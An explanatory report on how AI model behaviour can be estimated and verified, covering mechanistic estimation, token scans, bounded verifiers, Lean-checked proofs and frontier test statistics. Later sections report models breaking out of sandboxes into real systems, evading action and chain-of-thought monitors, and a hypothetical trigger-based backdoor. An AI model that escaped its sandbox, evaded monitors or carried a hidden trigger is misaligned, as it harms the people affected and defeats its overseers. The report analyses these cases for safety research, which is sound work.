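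The algorithm also has to treat repeated units separately. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, so a short approximation of its effect is accurate in wide networks. A unit's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink with width, so the same approximation would leave an error however wide the network is. The algorithm therefore handles such cases with separate formulas, which give exact variances if the totals are normally distributed. When K is odd, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. Without these two changes, the error no longer falls as the network gets wider, and the method is less accurate than sampling.

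### Random networks and a theorem

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MLPs with random, untrained weights, standard normal inputs and ReLU activations. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of sampling for the same number of FLOPs.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms had about a thousandth of sampling's error. With four hidden layers, the advantage was about 10-fold to 100-fold, where a 100-fold advantage means that sampling would need 100 times as many runs to match the algorithm. With eight, the algorithm that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often took longer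 to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, standard normal inputs and independent normal weights with variance 2/n, where n is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The basic algorithm matches sampling's time as n grows, provided that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If ε is also at most about 1/n, the factorized algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. Sampling needs at least about n² runs to reach that accuracy, or 65,536 runs at width 256.

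The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended to it. The theorem also leaves out the constant factors, so it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the method outperforms sampling. It limits only the average error over random choices of weights. The estimate for a particular network has neither a sound bound nor a confidence bound, and nothing in the output would show that it was badly wrong.

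The main weakness of these methods is that they become less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their experiments roughly fit this. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply this limit by 16 for the fourth-order method, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

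The method did best on rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation with a test of whether a unit's total exceeds 3, so the average output became a probability. Their third-order algorithm used as much computation as 5,695 random runs, and that many runs can hardly measure probabilities below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

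Reasoning from the weights can estimate the probability of an event without observing it, because the shape of a distribution determines its tail. A normally distributed total with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 about once in 294,000 inputs, which anyone can calculate from the mean and standard deviation. That far into the tail, however, a third-order cumulant of just 0.1 would typically more than double the probability. The event in this test is also much simpler than a harmful answer from a language model, or even the rare tokens that Wu and Hilton studied in trained transformers.

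Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### A contest with 32 layers

ARC says its methods "break down as the depth grows". In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve them, and predicted in the announcement that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The contest allowed any method. The networks had random weights and a width of 256, and in the first full round they had 32 layers.

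When that round closed in August, sampling-based methods led among the documented entries, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). A contestant wrote this survey with the help of a language model. Most entrants published nothing. According to the first version of the census, one contestant found 864 submissions that had scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers later removed the two entries with the most extreme scores, and by 18 August they had not announced results on fresh networks.

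The leading entries combined sampling with facts deduced from the network. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so the effect of an input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction has to be sampled. Several contestants replaced random directions with 66,048 carefully spread ones. One team also used a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer to correct the sampled average at the last layer, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

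The error of purely mechanistic entries stopped falling at a certain point, even with more computation. Errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they build up over 32 layers. Team Puffi built an estimator that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, partly by fitting some of its coefficients on other random networks. It still had about eight times the error of a structured sampling method, but it used only about 0.5 billion FLOPs, while one of the sampling-based entries used about 180 billion. Half a billion FLOPs is enough for at most a few hundred ordinary runs of such a network, and plain sampling with so few runs would be far less accurate. On deep random networks, mechanistic estimates can give a rough answer with little computation, but sampling can keep improving as computation increases.

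### Trained networks with fewer than 500 weights

ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which is much harder. In a random wide network, high-order cumulants are usually small enough to ignore, but training can make particular ones large because it selects weights whose combined effect is useful.

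ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for studying this problem. In the best-studied family, each network takes a list of random normal numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. The aim is to deduce from the weights how often the network is right.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
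| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

In a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight network's answer depends on the sign of ax₀ − bx₁, where a and b are positive and depend on which units are on. ARC's researchers found six cases. In four of them, the relative sizes of a and b guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network would always be right only if a and b were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers are almost the same, and geometry gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This estimate took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

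For the 32-weight network, checking every case separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar cases together. For the 432-weight network, they worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One of them holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. The other 11 units have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't account for the errors in their approximations. They used the idea to hand-build a larger network that is right 99% of the time, but this doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

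Sampling is very hard to beat at predicting average behaviour. Running the 432-weight network 10,000 times takes fewer than 30 million multiplications and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many noisy versions. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC still didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involved identifying structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

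### Counting what remains surprising

ARC also has a stricter test of an explanation, called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence is left once the explanation is known. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true adds one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 adds 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total includes coincidences inside the explanation and any remaining gap between the estimate and the network's real accuracy.

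For the 10-weight network, the researchers counted about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a and b in the first four cases, and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and considers 40 bits a plausible figure for this network.

Explaining a deep network by checking its cases one by one would fail this test, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

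### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of this programme, written by a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025. Matolcsi argues that some behaviour has no explanation in the weights. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and the text does so because of American politics. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the training data, it does not protect against a model that behaves well only to pass its tests.

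Matolcsi also doubts that a program searching for explanations could identify which facts are worth explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the same force explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything relevant to safety.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments under Matolcsi's post that ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about pure computation. In chess, for instance, it now aims to deduce how much losing the queen lowers a particular program's chance of winning, more accurately than it could by playing out games. ARC accepts only facts about outside data without explanation, and it prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the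 model itself. The researcher added that ARC no longer needs to decide which details deserve explaining. The explanation describes the model's general structure, and the estimator handles unimportant details by using more computation on each question.

This answer makes ARC's position easier to test, because a failure on a purely computational task would count clearly against it. It also makes ARC's task larger, and the 432-weight network is already an example of such a computational task. Another commenter from ARC conceded that any realistic use in AI safety will have to handle models trained on real data.

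Predicting average behaviour on real inputs also requires knowing how often properties of those inputs occur together, which depends on how people write and cannot be learned from the weights. Matolcsi gives an example in a later post on low probability estimation. Suppose a model does something catastrophic if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high.

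ARC replied that an estimate needs to reflect such a connection only if the model itself has learned it. Matolcsi never found a clear meaning for this standard, and doubts that an estimate that met it could predict how often a model will misbehave in use.

Winer proposes using samples to learn about the inputs but analysing the model mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Estimating that mean from the samples and then deducing the model's average output for the distribution gives a smaller error than averaging the model's outputs on the samples. Winer thinks samples of the data are safe to trust because nothing has shaped nature to look good to people, as training may have shaped a model. That argument is weaker when attackers or other AI systems write the inputs. ARC has done little concrete work on this part of the plan.

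A dangerous model could also misbehave only in response to a signal that no test distribution is likely to contain. Matolcsi repeats an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution that people can write down today gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be tiny, and training to reduce it would probably not remove the dangerous behaviour. ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases.

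According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually put the chance that their ambitious plans succeed at 10% to 20%, and Matolcsi's own figure is much lower. Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable for anyone who sees only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. Winer therefore expects ARC's tools will have to record a network's structure as training creates it. An outside auditor who received the weights without that record might be unable to estimate the network's average behaviour.

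## Which parts of a large language model's behaviour can still be checked completely?

An auditor who cannot list all of a language model's inputs or estimate its average behaviour from the weights can still answer narrower questions completely. The auditor can run the model on every input in a small set, or trace the different answers it could give to a single prompt. The auditor can also restrict or check the model's output without analysing or changing the network.

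### Every token, and every filling of a template

The smallest useful input set is the vocabulary. A model with 200,000 tokens has 200,000 one-token inputs, 4 × 10¹⁰ pairs and 8 × 10¹⁵ triples. At 10,000 runs a second, checking every single token takes 20 seconds, every pair 46 days and every triple about 25,000 years. Complete scans therefore usually put one token at a time into a fixed prompt.

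These scans find real faults because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text. A username can be common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own token, but so rare in the training text that the model barely learns what to do with it. Researchers call these glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for signs of them in the weights, such as unusually small numbers in the list that represents a token. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

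For one model, OLMo v1.7, the researchers also ran the prompts on all 49,575 suitable tokens and found 191 that were under-trained. The shortlist of 993 tokens needed only a fiftieth as many runs and contained 175 of these, missing 16. A random sample of the same size would have contained about four. Even the full run left out some vocabulary entries, such as tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that ordinary text never produces.

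The results of a scan depend heavily on the test. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, which had 32,000 to 262,144 tokens each, with three fixed prompts. The model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task, whereas Land and Bartolo usually confirmed only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Neither test would detect a word that the model has learned too strongly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes clusters of ethically concerning words in the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently because they appeared so often in the training text.

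Rescanning the whole vocabulary is especially useful after a repair. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the rules that build glitch tokens, so that the model would receive the same text in smaller pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the 22,026 glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the 106,230 working tokens, so total failures rose. In another model, deleting the rule for "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". Testing only the glitch tokens would have missed the newly broken ones. The researchers then chose a replacement for each glitch token separately, which fixed 85% of them on average and left every other token unchanged. Any change to the weights requires a new scan.

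Longer prompts can also be checked completely if they follow a fixed template. Suppose a pharmacy's software prompts a model with "Is it safe to take drug A with drug B?", and users pick both drugs from a menu of 2,000. There are about four million ordered pairs, few enough to run them all and compare the answers with a reference list. Because users can't type anything else, finding no errors supports a claim about every input the model can receive. If the pharmacy adds a box for free text, the claim covers only the template's wording, and Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request can greatly change the risk of a bad answer.

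### The tree of answers to one prompt

A single prompt can have an enormous number of possible answers. Sampling them wastes information, because one run of the network (a forward pass) gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole answer. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and their probabilities add up to 1.

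A verifier can explore the tree of possible answers and separately add up the probability of finished answers that obey a rule, finished answers that break it, and everything unexplored. If these totals are 90%, 2% and 8%, the violation rate lies between 2% and 10%. This range is certain to contain the true rate, unlike a confidence bound, and further exploration can only narrow it.

The verifier in *BEAVER* always expands the most probable unfinished branch. The paper proves that no other order resolves all branches above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes. It tests five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, on three rules. An answer breaks the privacy rule if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's leaked messages. It breaks the code rule if a scanner finds a known insecure pattern, and the toxicity rule if a classifier scores it at 0.5 or higher.

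The researchers used 300 of their deliberately provocative prompts for each rule. They limited answers to 16 tokens for the privacy rule and 32 for the other two. In the table, a prompt is risky if its violation rate is provably above 10%, and safe if it is provably 10% or less.

| Model | Average toxicity violation rate | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
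|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The developers compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky. But both tools had to prove the risk with certainty, and a tester who accepts a confidence bound needs much less evidence. If 10 of 20 sampled answers break the rule, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 27%, well above the 10% threshold. Sampling 20 answers of 32 tokens each takes at most 640 forward passes, while BEAVER used roughly 450 to 600 per toxicity prompt on most of the models.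 For prompts that fail this often, exploring the tree provides certainty but does not save much computation.

Longer answers are the main obstacle. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 95% at every step. Its most likely 32-token answer then has a probability of 19%, but its most likely 500-token answer has a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹². At 500 tokens, nearly all the probability is spread over answers that a verifier would not have time to explore, so the bounds would probably be vacuous.

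Nazeri and colleagues look only for a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Their program uses the model's activations to predict which branches lead to harm, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. A bad prediction wastes time but can't make the bound wrong. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to about 5% for their rate. The search proved that the rate was at least six in ten million. This shows that the model can give a harmful answer, but proving that such answers are rare would require an upper bound.

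Some tools save computation by dropping unlikely branches, which is safe only if they account for the lost probability. BEAVER does so by counting it as unexplored. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches α. A tree of depth L then holds at least α^L of the total probability, unless a separate cap on the number of tokens applies. With α = 0.99 and a depth of 32 tokens, up to 28% could be missing, so the rate of harm inside the tree is not an upper bound on the model's true rate. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a similar cut-off to check how likely a model is to produce text that resembles a given work, and describes the check as partial.

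Exploring alternatives can also expose problems in a model with a perfect test score. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studied a version of GPT-2 that plans manufacturing steps. The model scored 100% on its test set, but the test didn't measure how much probability it gave to plans that broke a requirement. Those plans don't appear when the software always picks the most likely token, but they can appear when it samples tokens instead.

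BEAVER applied the same approach to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts and explored the possible answers after each chain. When the code drafted in the reasoning obeyed the rule, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of breaking it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so reading only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

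### Blocking violations as the model writes

In constrained decoding, the software that picks the next token skips any token that would make an acceptable answer impossible. For example, if the answer has to be a date in the form 2026-12-05, then after "2026-1" the software allows only tokens that start with 0, 1 or 2, because no month has a number above 12.

The proof that this works is short. At the start, at least one acceptable answer is possible. The software permits only tokens that keep at least one acceptable answer possible, and it lets the answer end only when it is acceptable. Every finished answer therefore has the right form, for every prompt and every set of weights. This is a universal claim about a large language model's output, but proving it requires analysing only a small program, not the network.

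Constrained decoding works for any rule where a program can tell whether a partial answer can still be completed without breaking the rule. Examples are picking from a fixed list, matching a pattern such as a phone number, and following the grammar of a programming language or the JSON data format. Constrained decoding can also ban exact strings. Blocking all 3,294 email addresses could reduce violations of BEAVER's privacy rule to zero, although the model could still write an address with "at" in place of the @ sign.

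Rules about meaning are much harder to enforce. No grammar separates true statements from false ones, or good advice from bad. Computer code has an exact grammar, but no program can decide in every case whether code is secure. A required format can also hide a model's inability to answer a question. If the answer has to be a number, the model will write one whether or not it can find the right one.

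A length limit can cut an answer off before its last bracket, so the guarantee covers only finished answers. Blocking tokens also changes how often the remaining answers appear. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of the answers that start with A fit the required format, but all those that start with B do. Without constrained decoding, 92% of the answers that fit the format start with B. With it, 90% start with A, because A can lead to a valid answer and so isn't blocked. The software then forces the model into endings to which it assigns low probability.

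The guarantee also holds only if everyone uses the software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the constraints. BEAVER gives this as one reason to prefer verifying the model's own probabilities.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Some properties that are too complicated to enforce token by token are easy to check once the answer is complete. The correctness of a mathematical proof is the clearest example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their checks did not involve the network that helped find the proof, so the theorem is equally certain even if that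 network makes frequent mistakes or was trying to deceive its users.

The communities checked that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that every step is valid. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here s is any complex number and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The formal version is one line in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted the wording to suit the proof.

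According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the exported file is about 62 gigabytes and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Despite the file's size, one checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but nobody has to trust it, because the files are public and anyone can repeat them. Dozens of people have reported compiling the code successfully.

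The checkers themselves could contain errors. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, including in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. In response, Breitner created con-leche, the checker that ran for 3 minutes and 15 seconds. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

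A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI had released the month before, many of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post estimates that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but readers could easily assume so when a paper comes with Lean code.

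Checking answers stops bad ones from reaching the user, but it doesn't make the network more likely to produce a good one. If the network never finds a valid proof, the user gets nothing. Checking also requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, and no such program exists for most of what people ask chatbots.

Ordinary software can be checked partly by proof and partly by testing. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division, AWS, checks Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. AWS engineers prove security properties of a version of Cedar written in Lean, then run that version and the production software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input to the Lean version, but the engineers check that the production software matches it only on the inputs they test.

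### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs for AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as major infrastructure and should have to meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to demonstrate that the system is safe.

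Suppose an AI system chooses hourly doses of a drug, and the specification requires the level in the patient's blood to stay at or below 10 milligrams per litre. In the world model, the body removes at least 10% of the drug each hour and a dose adds at most 1 milligram per litre. If the level starts at 10 or below, then after an hour and another dose it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so it never exceeds the limit. If the pump limits the size of each dose, this proof holds for any network. But if a patient's kidneys remove only 5% an hour, the level can climb towards 20, and the proof would not reveal the problem.

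Sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model and specification for the cases that matter most. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of a human body or an economy, and people may change their behaviour in response to an AI system or try to defeat its safeguards. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* raised similar difficulties, though the workshop was not about this proposal. They found no single concise definition of safety and agreed that it depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. They also reported that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain, partly because such guarantees require assumptions about the environment.

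One reply is that a world model can use ranges wide enough to cover what people don't know, such as "at least 10%", so that the proof holds for every value in the range. But the workshop's participants warned that overestimating the worst case can make a system too cautious and therefore less safe. In the drug example, a rule that assumed the kidneys might remove none of the drug would forbid all further doses once the total reached 10, even for patients who needed them.

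Developers can also monitor the assumptions while the system is in use. Regular blood tests would show whether a patient's body clears the drug as fast as assumed in the model, and the pump could stop if it doesn't. Such monitoring needs something to measure, and according to the workshop report, the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is running. A pump has a few measurable quantities and a safe state to return to. The effects of a chatbot's advice depend on what people do with it, perhaps months later, so there may be nothing to measure in time.

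Another reply is that AI systems could do much of the modelling and proof writing. Results from 2026 support this for proofs. The Riemann hypothesis proof is far too long for a person to check line by line, but computers can check it in minutes. Formal verifiers have also settled safety properties of small control systems, such as the simulated drone.

These results do much less to resolve doubts about the specification. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and it fits on one line. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer. BEAVER's toxicity tests use a trained classifier instead, so the bounds are sound for the answers that the classifier labels toxic. If the classifier fails to recognise a kind of abuse, a model could produce that abuse in every answer and still have a proven violation rate of zero.

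## What do tests of frontier models establish about their behaviour in use?

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. The companies that build them publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model, and in risk reports, where they argue that its dangers are acceptable. Most of the results are percentages from samples. To interpret one, a reader needs to know what the testers counted, how many runs they did and where the inputs came from.

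### The same incidents at very different rates

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

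InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models reached the public internet and broke into real systems. That is about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate was almost 5,000 times higher, but its runs all used one challenge with the internet switched on, whereas Anthropic's audit covered several benchmarks in which models got online only because of a setup mistake.

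The first search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate gives the risk of the next hacking test, because that risk depends on how the testers set it up.

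The same questions apply to capability tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. The table adds 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treat the runs as independent.

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of AISI's test | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
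| Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests | 6 of 141,006 | 0.0043% | 0.0016% to 0.0093% |
| Mythos 5.2 rediscovered known vulnerabilities | about 1,639 of 1,829 | 89.6% | 88.1% to 91.0% |

The last interval is narrow, but it applies to already published vulnerabilities, so it doesn't establish what share of undiscovered ones the model would find.

A failure rate of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of cases tested. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If the test had a hundred cases, a result of 0% would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident, so it mainly checks whether one known kind of failure still occurs.

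### How precise is 3.1%?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%.

The precision of the 3.1% depends on the number of scenarios, and the reported percentages imply a minimum for that number. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each ran the same number of scenarios once, their results must differ by at least one scenario. In a small test, that difference would put the percentages further apart than the reported ones. The smallest number of scenarios that fits both figures is 359, where 11/359 rounds to 3.1% and 12/359 to 3.3%.

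| Scenarios | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 359 | 11 | 1.5% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 2.1% to 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 2.8% to 3.5% |

Any of these sample sizes is enough to show the drop from 39%, but even 10,000 scenarios are too few to reliably distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The intervals in the table are also too narrow if many scenarios are variations on a few templates.

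The interval applies to how Mythos 5.2 would do on more scenarios of the same kind, with the same tools and instructions. These scenarios are not typical tasks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of this type, which gives models routine work in an insecure sandbox and places something outside it that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had. A tester who counts every exit as a failure will report a higher failure rate than one who counts only misbehaviour after the exit.

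AISI tested whether models can escape a sandbox when asked to try. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In 45% of its attempts in the least protected sandbox, the model escaped without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting refusals as runs without an escape lowers the rate to 16%. The 45% is the better guide to what the model could do if it stopped refusing, but the 3.1% is closer to what it does unasked.

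### Right once and right every time

A model that usually behaves well may still fail when somebody repeats a request or changes its wording slightly. A test that asks each question once measures how often the model is right, but not whether it is consistently right.

A model that scores 97% with one try per question might always fail on the same 3% of questions, or it might have a 3% chance of failing on every question at each try. In the first case, repeating the questions would leave the score at 97%. In the second, the model would get 86% of questions right five times in a row, and only 54% twenty times in a row. A tester can tell the two cases apart by asking each question many times and counting only the questions that the model gets right every time.

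The precautions needed depend on whether a model gives harmful answers consistently or occasionally. If it always gives a harmful answer to certain requests, blocking those requests solves the problem. If it occasionally gives one to any request of some type, testing each request once will miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer, and a user who keeps retrying will eventually get one.

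### From test conditions to ordinary use

Converting the 3.1% into a rate for real tasks requires knowing how often real tasks offer a similar opening. If one task in 1,000 does, and Mythos 5.2 takes the opening 3.1% of the time, there would be 31 incidents per million tasks. If only one in 100,000 does, there would be about one incident per three million tasks. The test doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Its inputs differ from those in use, which statisticians call a distribution shift. The testers created this difference on purpose, because ordinary tasks would produce too few failures to study.

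Small changes to the setup can matter as much as the choice of task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of one third to about 1%. Two companies using the same model could therefore face very different risks if they give it different instructions.

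Customers may not be using the system that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. According to Pogorelec, when Fable's safeguards block a request, the customer gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 if the request is about cybersecurity, or from Opus 5 if it is about biology. A test of the underlying model with its safeguards off measures behaviour that most customers never encounter, although it shows what they might encounter if the safeguards failed.

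Developers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring real use. In a report that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that one group of unwanted behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. At a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases daily. Monitoring uses real inputs, but its results depend on the monitor detecting unwanted behaviour. They also describe only past use, and people start using a model for new tasks as soon as it can do them.

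### People who choose inputs to cause failure

A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker, who can discard thousands of failed attempts and reuse the one that works. Angell and colleagues' rewordings could greatly raise the risk of a harmful answer, even though the program that produced them was not designed to cause harm.

In some tests, researchers search for failures or tell the model to misbehave. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. It notes that this result comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors. Such tests show that a model can misbehave, but they don't measure how often it does so in use.

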